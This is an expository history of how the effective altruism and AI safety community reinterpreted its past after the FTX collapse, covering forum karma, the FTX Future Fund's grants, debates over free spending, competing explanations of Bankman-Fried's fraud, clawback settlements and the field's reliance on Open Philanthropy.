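# How the AI safety community reassessed its past after the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis

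## The community, its institutions and its view of itself in 2022

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had defrauded its customers. The AI safety community, made up of people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence, lost one of its largest funders. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost control of the company within days. Two of the directors had ties to the AI safety community. After each event, members of the community asked which of their leaders, donors, alliances and confident beliefs had been mistakes, and how much of this anyone could have foreseen.

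### Effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. It grew out of a student circle in Oxford around 2009, and its early members mostly gave part of their income to charities that fight disease and poverty. Over the next decade many of them adopted longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. Many also concluded that preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI might do more good than anything else.

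The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for essays on clear thinking. Much of the early writing on AI risk appeared there. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, organisers and writers who try to reduce that risk. Many of them are effective altruists or rationalists or both, but plenty of effective altruists care only about global health or farm animals, and some safety researchers want neither label. The field was so small that a single new donor could change a great deal. Stephen McAleese, in an estimate on the EA Forum, put the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at about 300, growing by some 28% a year.

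### The two forums and what their votes measure

Most of the arguments took place on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, which runs on software derived from LessWrong's. Readers of both sites vote posts up or down, and a post's karma is the sum of these votes. Karma is not a reliable poll of readers, because some votes count for more than others. According to the EA Forum's *Vote strength*, a normal vote counts for one or two points and a strong vote for one to 16, depending on how much karma the voter already has. A total of 568 points could come from 71 strong votes by users with 5,000 karma each or from 568 one-point votes by newcomers.

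*Revisiting the karma system* (2022) objected that the most active users, who are probably also the most committed effective altruists, have the heaviest votes. Toby Tremlett, a moderator, defended the weighting in *Poll* (2025), a thread on the same question, arguing that people with high karma mostly have good taste in posts. Both may be right, and either way karma scores reflect the views of the community's core more than those of its wider membership.

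A vote does not necessarily mean agreement either. A guide to the Forum's norms by Lizka, a former member of its staff, asks people to vote for what others would find useful to read, and not to use strong votes to say "I agree". Aldred, a moderator, conceded in *Will Aldred's shortform* that these guidelines are buried deep in a long document. technicalities (2022) complained in *Norms and features for the Forum* that in practice an upvote could mean agreement, rigour, novelty, a warm feeling or a wish to encourage the writer. The same post reports a check of 20 randomly chosen high-karma posts, from which technicalities guessed that about 30% of such posts have significant flaws in their reasoning, with a range of 10% to 50%.

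*"Two-factor" voting* (Reinstein, 2022) noted that LessWrong had separate agreement votes on comments by June 2022. The EA Forum added them in September, also only for comments. Posts from spring 2022 therefore have no agreement count, and a high score on one shows that active members thought it worth reading.

### Funders, organisations and companies

Open Philanthropy was the largest grantmaker close to EA. Its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The newer FTX Future Fund used FTX money to make grants for long-term causes, including AI safety. It announced in 2022 that it would give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. It also let "regrantors", people outside its staff, recommend grants. A commenter under jenn's *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025)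 estimates that the fund awarded roughly $150 million to $200 million before the collapse.

Effective Ventures (EV) was the legal parent of several central organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Lightcone Infrastructure, on the rationalist side, runs LessWrong and in 2022 also ran shared offices in Berkeley for people working on AI risk. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote the software the EA Forum is based on and was for years one of the forum's most active commenters.

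Two AI companies had staff and money from these circles. OpenAI, founded as a non-profit in 2015, received a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its declared purpose. Bankman-Fried led its investment round in spring 2022, and Moskovitz and Tuna also held a stake. Funding AI companies, joining their boards or working for them in the hope of making them safer came to be known as the inside strategy. The strategy had critics in 2022, but following it was a normal career choice for someone worried about AI.

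### Money, influence and a model donor

Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. The movement had debated for years whether it was shorter of money or people, and Todd thought the creation of FTX had helped tip the balance towards a surplus of money. In 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, a talk that October, he said the sum had grown almost fivefold since 2015, or 37% a year, but warned that such figures could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* later put the peak at close to $50 billion, in mid-2022. Forbes then valued Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion, so his holdings, in a volatile industry, made up nearly half of the total.

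People drew confidence from these numbers. William MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, recalled the movement's first rented office, a badly lit basement room under an estate agent's in Oxford. MacAskill, a philosopher who had co-founded the movement and now advised the Future Fund, estimated that it had since turned about $200 million of spending into more than $30 billion of pledged wealth. He also revisited the value of the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away a share of one's income. An early estimate had valued each pledge at $70,000, which some people had called too optimistic. MacAskill wrote that even if Bankman-Fried had been the only one of the 7,000 members to give anything, each pledge would still have been worth $2 million. MacAskill took this as evidence that sceptics had been too timid, but it is equally evidence of how far the movement's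 measure of its own success had come to depend on one member.

Bankman-Fried was also a moral example. MacAskill thought it "awesome" that a billionaire was vegan and drove a Corolla. *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of the economist Tyler Cowen's show Conversations with Tyler, introduced him as "a leading practitioner of effective altruism". The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sam Bankman-Fried*, released that summer, advertised the $100 million he was giving that year for work on AI and pandemics.

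The fullest statement of the ideal was the introduction to an interview that 80,000 Hours (2022) recorded in February and released in April. The host, Rob Wiblin, reprinted it after the collapse in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. Its argument was that a person offered a certain $1 million or a 10% chance of $15 million, to keep, should take the certain million, because a fifteenth million adds little to anyone's life. A donor offered a certain $1 billion to give away or a 10% chance of $15 billion should instead compare expected values, because the world's problems can absorb far more money than any donor has. The 10% chance has an expected value of $1.5 billion, which is more than the certain $1 billion. The introduction called this approach "totally rational but rarely seen" and named Bankman-Fried as its champion. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts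 only the money the donor gives or fails to give and leaves out how a lost bet affects everyone else.

The movement's influence seemed to be growing along with its money. Matt Reardon, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, remembers friendly press, big groups at top universities and a well-funded effective altruist running for Congress. In 2026 he wrote with some longing of a year when the movement's ascent "seemed unstoppable". Ugarte was similarly optimistic at the time, writing in a July 2022 student essay, *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, that the community "feels more vibrant than ever".

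### The free-spending debate

Not everyone was comfortable with the money. In March, Nathan Young (2022) published *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*. Young had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university and could now consider applying for five times that. Young saw little evidence that the main funders had lowered their standards. But people were joking that any whim, even learning to rollerblade, deserved an application to the Future Fund, and Young worried that outsiders would come to see the movement as full of grifters. The post also thanks Bankman-Fried, at some length, for "working hard, taking risks and giving away money".

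In April, CitizenTen (2022), a pseudonymous newcomer, made the point more bluntly in *The vultures are circling*, describing 16-year-olds with grants above the median American salary and online groups where people swapped tips for gaming the application process. The mechanism is Goodhart's law. Once applicants know which signs of promise a grantmaker looks for, they imitate those signs, which then stop being a guide to real promise. CitizenTen still opposed stricter funding and tests of loyalty, arguing that either would drive out the unusual people the grants were meant to find. When commenters asked for evidence, CitizenTen replied that it was hearsay and anecdote, and had also written in the post that the problem "has yet to become an actual problem".

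George Rosenfeld (2022) made the more careful case six days later in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*. Student groups whose members had once felt guilty about restaurant meals now held weekly dinners at the movement's expense, and Rosenfeld had met both critics and committed members who found this wasteful and self-serving. Rosenfeld also worried that the money would distort people's judgement. A first-year student who discovers that founding a longtermist group brings pay, flights and free retreats might not look very hard for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld knew of organisers who were not convinced but followed the money anyway, and noted that people who live on grants will hesitate to publish criticism of the funders.

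One commenter, by contrast, had taken the old frugality as a sign that effective altruists did not really believe their own cost-benefit calculations. Another, who did hiring, said more candidates asked why the salary was so low if the work was so important than asked why it was so high. So generosity might repel some idealists and attract others, but nobody in the discussion had data on which effect was larger.

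MacAskill replied on 10 May, granting most of the worries and grouping them under "commission", the harm that money can do through extravagance, flattery of funders and weak projects that never end. MacAskill thought the more likely failure was "omission", the good that never happens because people think too small. The argument again rested on expected value. A retreat costing $200 per student would pay for itself if the chance of producing a $100 million donor exceeded one in 500,000 per student, and MacAskill thought the real chance was far higher. MacAskill called the right attitude "judicious ambition". The post received 569 karma and Rosenfeld's received 568.

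Ben Kuhn replied later that month that both had missed the main danger, which was grift. He argued that people who want only money and power tend to outcompete people who also care about the mission, because they spend all their effort on getting them. Once in place, they prefer colleagues like themselves and control what their superiors hear. Kuhn concluded that such a system, left alone, drifts towards being all grift. Commenters doubted the last step, since grantees must eventually show results and a swindler could earn more elsewhere. Kuhn's evidence was also thin, consisting of some second-hand remarks and one grantee who admitted having a weak case by the donors' own standards.

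These critics foresaw opportunists and bad publicity, and some also saw that money would distort people's judgement, but they did not foresee fraud by the donor. MacAskill did mention that funding could shrink "especially if FTX crashes", but he treated this as a market risk. In the discussion under Young's post, one commenter worried about cheap attacks on "taking money from internet billionaires", and another replied that a person could object to such money in good faith. The discussion was about reputation, and nobody asked how FTX had made its money.

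A long comment under MacAskill's post shows most plainly where people assumed danger would come from. Its writer predicted a "market for lemons", in which no one could tell honest people from schemers any longer. The writer also warned that the movement's wealth and good name were "ultimately borrowed" from a few benefactors, including Bankman-Fried, who would withdraw both if the community disgraced them. It did not occur to the writer that a benefactor might disgrace the community.

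The community was already familiar with the idea of a successful liar. In *Liars*, a post from the same April, Piper (2022) describes how fabricators get away with it for years because the people who suspect them have little to gain by speaking up, and advises readers to consider the possibility that someone is simply lying. The post is about journalists, researchers and a French expert on serial killers. In the comments, Young proposed that people bet on whether a newspaper would expose a given person as a fraud, perhaps starting with scientists. In January 2023 a reader remarked that the post "hits very differently post-SBF".

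### Took hold, contested or dropped

A reinterpretation of the past took hold if later writers treat it as settled or institutions act on it. Good evidence includes a changed rule, board or grant policy, or its use as a premise by people who disagree about much else. A reinterpretation is contested if informed people have recently argued both sides. It was dropped if it once had support but a search finds no follow-up. "Dropped" is the least certain verdict, since organisations also change course in private. A karma score cannot establish any of these verdicts, because a new account of the past can be popular for a week and change nothing.

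On the evidence of later posts, the worry about opportunists is contested, although in 2024 a reader could reasonably have called it dropped. The bankruptcy removed the money and ended most of the argument, and jenn wrote in December 2025 that the conversation "had barely started" when FTX fell. By then the prospect of large gifts from Anthropic's staff had revived it. *Maybe this will sound impolite* (2026) quoted CitizenTen's warning again, this time about an expected $37 billion to $100 billion. A commenter under jenn's post had already replied that no great debate was necessary, because rich donors would probably run their own giving and the movement could adapt if the money came.

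## First explanations of the FTX collapse

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, which held customers' money while they traded. Bankman-Fried also owned Alameda Research, a trading firm. FTX officially treated Alameda like any other customer, but had lent it billions of dollars of customers' deposits, against FTX's own terms of service. Alameda had lost much of the money and put more of it into investments it could not sell quickly.

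Early in November 2022, Alameda's balance sheet leaked. Much of the firm's apparent wealth was FTT, a token that FTX had created. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that he would sell more than $500 million of FTT. The price fell, and customers withdrew about $5 billion before FTX stopped paying them. Binance agreed to buy the company but withdrew after examining its books. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. FTX's new chief executive, who had earlier handled Enron's bankruptcy, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

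A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. Three of his closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, had pleaded guilty and testified against him. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The appeals judges upheld the conviction, finding that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" while assuring customers that their money was safe (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). They also upheld an $11 billion forfeiture order. They considered his claim that he could have repaid customers in full irrelevant (Law360, *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*). He applied for a presidential pardon the same week as the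 ruling (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*).

In November 2022, the people trying to explain the collapse had newspaper reports, a leaked balance sheet and their own memories of Bankman-Fried, but none of this record. They disagreed mainly about how much effective altruism was to blame.

### A betrayal of principles

Bankman-Fried was a student when MacAskill introduced him to effective altruism. As FTX collapsed, MacAskill resigned as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund and posted a statement on Twitter and then on the EA Forum. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customer deposits to bail out Alameda, and he promised to apologize if new information cleared them. But if they had deceived people, he wrote, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". To show that these principles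 already existed, he cited passages in his own book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles.

Wiblin, who had interviewed Bankman-Fried for 80,000 Hours that spring, took much the same view. He wrote that no plausible ethics lets a person lose money trading and then take other people's money to make more risky bets in the hope of winning it back. He thought the movement had been too quick to trust people who had not earned it, and he expected to be less trusting himself, perhaps of everyone.

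On this account, the movement's ideas were sound and Bankman-Fried ignored them. The doctrine would need little change, though leaders would need to emphasize moral limits more and choose their friends more carefully. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist writer and former trader, objected that what a philosopher writes in a book does not matter if readers take away the opposite message when it counts. MacAskill had conceded part of this in his statement, writing that he used to think worries about the misuse of EA ideas were speculative and unlikely, but that he "was probably wrong."

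The trial left no doubt that Bankman-Fried had deceived people. He had falsified business records, and Kaplan found that he had also lied repeatedly on the witness stand. It is much less clear whether he ever held the principles he is supposed to have betrayed. A few days after the bankruptcy, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by text whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. He answered that a lot of it was, but not all. This could mean that he never cared about doing good, but Mowshowitz read it as an admission that his talk of honesty and restraint was fake and his utilitarianism was real.

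This explanation also has trouble accounting for the number of people involved. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill stressed that Ellison, Wang and Singh had committed the fraud along with Bankman-Fried. He wrote that everyone who spoke to him about Singh had described Singh as kind, thoughtful and honest. One dishonest person can fool a movement with sound principles, but it is more worrying when the fraud involves four people who worked together for years at a company that had recruited its first staff from effective altruism.

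### Weak governance

James Fodor, a long-standing member of the effective altruism movement with no inside knowledge of FTX, argued within days that the collapse was part of a pattern. In *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA* (Fodor, 2022), he wrote that effective altruists like to talk about philosophy and careers but find boards, audits and record-keeping dull. He said they give money to clever people who share their values and then leave them alone.

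Fodor's examples went back to 2009, when weak financial oversight at the Singularity Institute, an early AI risk organisation, allowed the theft of more than $100,000. The Centre for Effective Altruism had kept inadequate records and gone through several chief executives between 2016 and 2019, with too little supervision from its board. 80,000 Hours had kept poor financial records in 2018. Former members of three organisations on the rationalist side had reported unhealthy concentrations of power. He wanted every organisation to be able to say who answers to whom, who has a conflict of interest, how it makes and records decisions, and how a junior person can complain about a senior one.

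Several commenters blamed the movement's growth. One wrote that trust works in a small group because everyone knows everyone and warnings spread quickly, but that in a large movement a dishonest person can move on to a different crowd. Another thought that years of recruiting students had left the movement short of people who knew how to manage an organisation or check a partner's accounts. When commenters discussed how to spot psychopaths, one replied that most people who commit abuses have normal brains, so controls need to work on everyone.

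A related dispute broke out under MacAskill's statement, over the news that Bankman-Fried and Ellison, who ran Alameda, had been a couple. Several people thought someone should have treated this as a warning sign, but Yudkowsky disagreed. He argued that FTX and Alameda could gain so much by colluding that any check which depended on whether their chief executives were dating was already worthless. In his view, an auditor should assume the worst about two such firms and ask for proof of where the money is, a control that FTX did not have. A commenter who worked in financial risk management answered that a romance adds its own danger, because people take risks for a partner that they would not take for a business associate.

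There is overwhelming evidence of bad governance at FTX itself. MacAskill later said that the company had no functional board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. Wang testified that a change to FTX's code had allowed Alameda's account to have a negative balance since 2019. An independent risk officer would have had good reason to stop this.

Fodor's larger claim about the movement is harder to establish. He admitted that he had no data on whether effective altruists govern themselves worse than comparable groups. Most of his cases are also charities with bad bookkeeping, whereas FTX was a company that effective altruists outside it did not control. Eric Neyman, another forum member, asked at the time that anyone proposing a reform explain in some detail how it would have led to a better outcome. Fodor's proposals do not pass this test easily. A stronger board at the Centre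 for Effective Altruism would not have given FTX a finance department, though it might have made the charity ask whether FTX had one before taking the money. Mowshowitz warned of the opposite failure, in which an organisation follows every best practice, funds nothing worthwhile and makes sure that nobody gets the blame.

### Naive consequentialism and the appetite for risk

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences, and utilitarianism is the version that counts everyone's wellbeing. A naive consequentialist breaks ordinary moral rules whenever a direct estimate of the results seems to favour doing so. Many people suspected that Bankman-Fried had reasoned this way, and some had apparently taken it for granted. One newcomer to the forum was astonished by the outrage because they had assumed that most effective altruists knew about FTX's dubious dealings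 in crypto tokens and accepted them "because consequentialism".

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote the best-known reply, arguing that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable. Within about a week, his post had the highest karma of any in the forum's history. Hubinger called himself about as hardcore a utilitarian as it is possible to be, so he could not simply appeal to a rule. He argued that people are very good at convincing themselves that their own power and money serve the common good, so they should be suspicious of a persuasive case for fraud. He added that people who credibly commit never to cheat gain partners who would otherwise stay away. He also argued that if FTX had committed fraud, the damage would probably exceed all the good its grants had done.

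A commenter challenged him on the second point, arguing that the advantages of keeping such a commitment are surely not infinite and that a few billion dollars is a lot of money. Others replied that nobody in that position can be sure enough of escaping detection, and that a company with a $500 million shortfall and $30 billion in assets can admit the problem and ask for help. This answer is sensible, but it still depends on a calculation, and someone overconfident in his own estimates will reach a different conclusion.

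Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had warned of the danger in general terms two months before the collapse. He wrote that effective altruism is about maximising the good, and that maximising is perilous because pushing one goal as far as possible tends to sacrifice whatever that goal leaves out. He thought the movement depended on its members being more moderate than its central idea, but Bankman-Fried was not moderate and had said so publicly.

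In their interview, Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left by then is roughly 0.12%. The expected value comes from that unlikely outcome, in which the world's value has doubled ten times. Traders who want their capital to grow over many bets often use the Kelly criterion, under which they would stake 2% of it on each even-money bet at these odds. Bankman-Fried had written Twitter threads defending bets larger than the Kelly stake.

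Mowshowitz concluded that the failure of FTX was not a "black swan", a disaster that nobody could have expected. He thought anyone who paid attention could have known that Alameda might collapse, because it borrowed money at short notice, made long-term bets that crypto would rise, and had an owner who advertised his love of risk. He considered it much less certain that Bankman-Fried would then steal from customers, but thought it a mistake to be confident that he would not. He counted himself among those who had failed to put the clues together.

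If this explanation is right, the movement has to change what it teaches. In 2024 MacAskill said that he had treated the confusion of effective altruism with naive utilitarianism as a misunderstanding to clear up afterwards, and that he now meant to present the ideas within "the whole of morality" from the start. He also proposed that effective altruists follow a stricter standard of conduct, which he compared to driving at the 30 mph limit when everyone else drives at 35. A commenter objected that Bankman-Fried had been driving at 60 while people who saw it did nothing, so the lesson was to stop reckless colleagues, not to make careful people more careful.

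Some testimony directly supports this explanation. Ellison told the jury that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" worked within utilitarianism. She also described his willingness to flip a coin for the fate of the world, which Kaplan cited at the sentencing.

Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism still doesn't explain why he took the money. The appeals judges noted that customer funds went into real estate, political contributions and investments, which is as consistent with buying influence as with philanthropy. Moskovitz saw him as a gambler who kept doubling down to save his reputation and wealth. A commenter under Wiblin's thread pointed out that plenty of traders who had never heard of utilitarianism have done the same, and that it is easy to believe you will accept a huge loss gracefully until you face one. Mowshowitz also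 thought the scheme was stupid on its own terms, because Alameda ran enormous risks for very little expected gain and FTX had given its main rival the tokens that could ruin it. The philosophy may have removed an inhibition without much influence on his specific decisions.

### One man's crime

While others were proposing reforms, a writer using the name burner warned against overreaction. In *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* (2022), burner argued that the disaster was no reason to give up ambition, abandon AI risk for mosquito nets, or treat earning money to give it away as shameful. Burner was also sceptical of critics who said they had known all along, and of most instant verdicts on moral philosophy, and advised leaving the movement's priorities unchanged. Scott Alexander later made a broader case against learning too much from one disaster.

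An approving commenter wrote that a bad actor who fools people is sometimes "just a bad actor who fools people". In support, people pointed out that Bankman-Fried had fooled many professionals. Sequoia, SoftBank and BlackRock had all invested. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1.3%. Some members of the community had held more negative views, but anyone with good evidence of fraud could have made a fortune by betting against the company.

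Mowshowitz gave little weight to the fact that investors had also missed the fraud. A venture capital fund expects most of its investments to go to zero and profits from the few that succeed, so it has little reason to search hard for fraud. Effective altruists also had more at stake than an investor did. Young (2022) argued in *How could we have avoided this?* that a movement with so much of its wealth in one man's hands should have known that his downfall, whatever the cause, would be a catastrophe for it.

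The strongest objection to burner came from a commenter and concerned the movement's critics. If they had long said that the movement was vulnerable to a crisis of power and leadership, while most members denied it, then the crisis was evidence for the critics, even if they were spiteful and argued in bad faith. This follows from Bayes' rule, provided that such a crisis was more likely on the critics' view than on the members' view. How far anyone should change their mind depends on how specific the predictions were, and the commenter admitted that some critics had made theirs more specific after the event.

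The criminal case mostly supported burner's side. Prosecutors charged individuals, and the jury convicted Bankman-Fried of crimes that nobody in effective altruism had told him to commit. But four people took part, so it was not literally one man's crime. A criminal trial also does not settle whether the movement made the fraud easier, for example by supplying Alameda's first employees and much of its first capital, or by giving FTX a reputation for honesty in a disreputable industry. Sequoia's profile of Bankman-Fried, published shortly before the collapse, had presented ethical behaviour as FTX's competitive advantage.

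### The base-rate argument

A commenter under MacAskill's 2024 post thought it was not simply bad luck that the fraudster was an effective altruist. Effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds of all time, the commenter wrote, but accounted for only about a millionth of the world's population and less than 0.1% of its startups, perhaps only 0.01%.

If each of the ten largest frauds had a 0.1% chance of coming from a company run by effective altruists, the chance that at least one did would be about 1% (1 − 0.999^10). If each had a 0.01% chance, the result would drop to 0.1%, and if each chance equaled effective altruists' share of the world population, it would be one in 100,000. The last figure means little, because hardly anyone is ever in a position to steal $8 billion. But 1% is low enough to make bad luck seem a poor explanation.

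The calculation is unfair because people singled out effective altruists only after FTX collapsed, when they asked which small group its founder belonged to. A fair test would have named the group in advance and then waited to see who committed the next great frauds. The founder had also studied physics at MIT, attended a summer camp for gifted young mathematicians and traded at Jane Street. By the same calculation, each of these tiny groups is responsible for a tenth of the largest frauds in history, yet nobody concludes that maths camps make people more likely to commit fraud.

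Choosing the group after the fraud is known greatly changes the probability. Imagine 100 separate communities, each with 0.1% of the world's startups. Together they have 10% of the startups, so the chance that at least one of the ten largest frauds comes from one of these communities is 1 minus 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 65%. One of the communities would therefore be likely to produce such a fraud, and its members would then calculate that the odds against this had been about 100 to 1.

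The 10% figure is also uncertain because it rests on one case. A standard 95% confidence interval for one event in ten runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The figure also depends on how many frauds the list includes. If the list has 100 entries and FTX is still the only one from effective altruism, the share falls to 1% and the chance of at least one such case rises to almost 10%.

In an earlier thread, a commenter replied to a similar argument by questioning whether the largest frauds should be used at all. The commenter argued that how big a fraud grows is mostly chance, so it is better to count the people who are able and willing to defraud through a company. They guessed that finance alone produces at least a dozen such people a year. A dozen a year makes 120 over ten years, and if effective altruism's share is 0.1%, which is also a guess, the chance that it supplies at least one of them is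 about 11%. A case like this would then be unlucky but not very surprising.

The forum post *YCombinator fraud rates* examined companies from the startup programme Y Combinator to get a base rate for disasters like FTX. A later count of accusations against billionaires who had signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of their wealth, found that misconduct among big donors was fairly common. The 0.1% figure compares FTX with every small software company in the world. Y Combinator companies and big donors seem the right groups to look at instead, because a movement that depends on very rich founders takes on their risks.

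Part of the argument holds. If membership of effective altruism made a founder ten times as likely to commit a major fraud, the chance of at least one such fraud among ten founders would be 9.6% instead of 1%, so even a single case is some evidence for that idea. It is weak evidence after allowing for how the group was chosen. The same commenter had better evidence in the people and resources that effective altruists gave to FTX and the moral reasoning its leaders shared. One can check these causal claims without deciding how many startups there are.

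### The explanation that later writers assumed

By 2024 MacAskill's view had changed a lot since his first statement. He now argued against "EA exceptionalism", the belief that effective altruists are more honest than other people of their background, and admitted that he had been too quick to trust anyone who seemed to be on the same team. He wrote that the way to predict how people will behave is to look at their incentives and at how their organisation is governed. He thought that better sharing of opinions about Bankman-Fried's character might have helped a bit, but that knowing how badly FTX was run would have helped "a lot more".

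This is close to Fodor's explanation, the one that took hold and that institutions acted on. Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of EV's American arm, published an account in October 2024 of the changes there since the collapse, and the Longterm Wiki's summary describes reforms of governance, finance and operations. Robinson's post links to Fodor's, as does a July 2025 post on the movement's structural flaws. The governance explanation probably spread more easily because people could accept it without first settling what Bankman-Fried was thinking. Whether they blame utilitarianism or one dishonest man, people can agree that a company holding billions of dollars of other people's money should have a chief financial officer.

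People still disagree about what part naive consequentialism played. Hubinger's conclusion that fraud is unacceptable was widely accepted almost at once, but it does not explain what happened. In April 2024, an anonymous forum member was still asking for a proper review of how far the movement's ideas and support had contributed to the crime, though they mainly blamed the lack of regulation of crypto exchanges.

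## What was lost in money and trust

After FTX collapsed, the Future Fund could no longer pay what it had promised, and FTX's creditors wanted back some of the money the fund had already paid out. The loss of trust was harder to measure, but Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, was running its regular survey of the movement when FTX fell and added questions about the crisis.

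### What the Future Fund had given

By mid-June 2022, less than four months after its public launch, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It expected to commit another $25 million soon. The total of about $157 million is near the low end of the $150 million to $200 million estimated for the fund's lifetime.

AI received 76 of these grants but about $20 million, less than pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). A later count from the fund's database puts AI safety at about $32 million by August, though the fund may never have paid some of it. The grants ranged from $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building an AI research assistant, to $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference.

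After the bankruptcy, *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* (2022) relayed a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised a much larger sum, more than $530 million, to over 70 AI-related organisations. But $500 million of this was the investment in Anthropic, for which FTX received shares. The remaining $30 million or so is consistent with the database count.

Most AI safety groups therefore lost more expected funding than cash. If the fund had kept up its early pace for a full year, it would have given AI safety more than $60 million, compared with the roughly $46 million Open Philanthropy spent on it in 2023. When the fund's staff resigned, they warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. Nobody seems to have published a list of the grantees who lost promised money, so the total is unknown.

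### Clawbacks and settlements

In a clawback, a bankruptcy estate demands that recipients return money the company paid out before it failed. Under US law, the estate can generally recover payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received nothing of comparable value for the payment. An honest recipient can keep the money to the extent that it gave something of value in exchange. This protects a landlord or a supplier much better than a charity, because a charity normally gives its donors nothing in return.

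The count of the fund's AI grants leaves out those made after 1 August 2022 because different rules apply to the last 90 days before a bankruptcy, but older grants were not safe either.

FTX's lawyers worked down a list of more than 1,200 donations, starting with the largest. They concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth, according to Open Philanthropy's post *FTX Examiner Report* (2024), which passed on the findings of an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing any of them. But the post also mentions many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demands, and urges readers to assume that FTX's lawyers will see their comments. Warnings like this can't have helped people speak frankly about what had happened.

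Effective Ventures (EV) made the largest known repayment from the movement. In December 2023, its *EV updates* announced that its British and American charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity returned about $4.2 million, so the American one returned about $22.5 million. If the examiner's $70 million includes these payments, as seems likely from the dates, EV paid 38% of it and the other non-profits paid less than $1 million each on average.

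EV had to reassure its remaining donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors. It explained that the money for the creditors had either come from FTX or came from donors who knew and approved of its purpose. In the same announcement, EV said it would break up over one to two years, with the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects becoming independent organisations. The crisis had made the disadvantages of keeping them legally joined much more obvious.

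Lightcone could not fully repay the about $4 million it had received from FTX through the charity that was its legal sponsor. It had spent almost all of the money on its offices, LessWrong and a related forum for AI researchers. Habryka offered the estate about $700,000. He considered this a large fraction of Lightcone's assets and reserves, and more than it had left unspent or uncommitted when FTX fell. He said the estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer and took the matter to court.

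On the EA Forum, a critic found this hard to reconcile with how openly Habryka had spoken about the movement's part in the harm FTX did, and thought Lightcone should have settled or repaid the money. The critic also cited the estate's complaint that Lightcone had ignored several of its messages. Habryka answered that there was little left to return, since Lightcone was out of money by early 2023 and in the red until about the third quarter. He had asked his two biggest funders for money specifically to repay FTX's creditors, and Open Philanthropy had declined. The two cases differ mainly in who could find a donor to fund the repayment, so the difference is little evidence of how sorry anyone was.

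### Dependence on one funder

When the Future Fund closed, the AI safety field lost the fund's money and the judgement of the people who had picked many of its grants. Before the collapse, a researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down could apply to the Future Fund. The fund had also brought in more than 100 new judges, called regrantors, with budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and it usually approved or rejected their proposals within 72 hours. Regrantors had picked 60 of its first 76 AI grants, worth about $11 million.

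This independence was limited because the fund's head, Nick Beckstead, had come from Open Philanthropy, and the fund's staff screened regrantors' proposals for possible harm and conflicts of interest. Still, it was the only other funder in the field with ambitions comparable to Open Philanthropy's.

In 2023 the three main philanthropic funders of AI safety were Open Philanthropy (about $46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (about $30 million), and the Long-Term Future Fund (about $4.3 million). Open Philanthropy supplied about 57% of the total. Its share would have been 32% if the Future Fund had survived and given $64 million that year, double what it had given up to August 2022.

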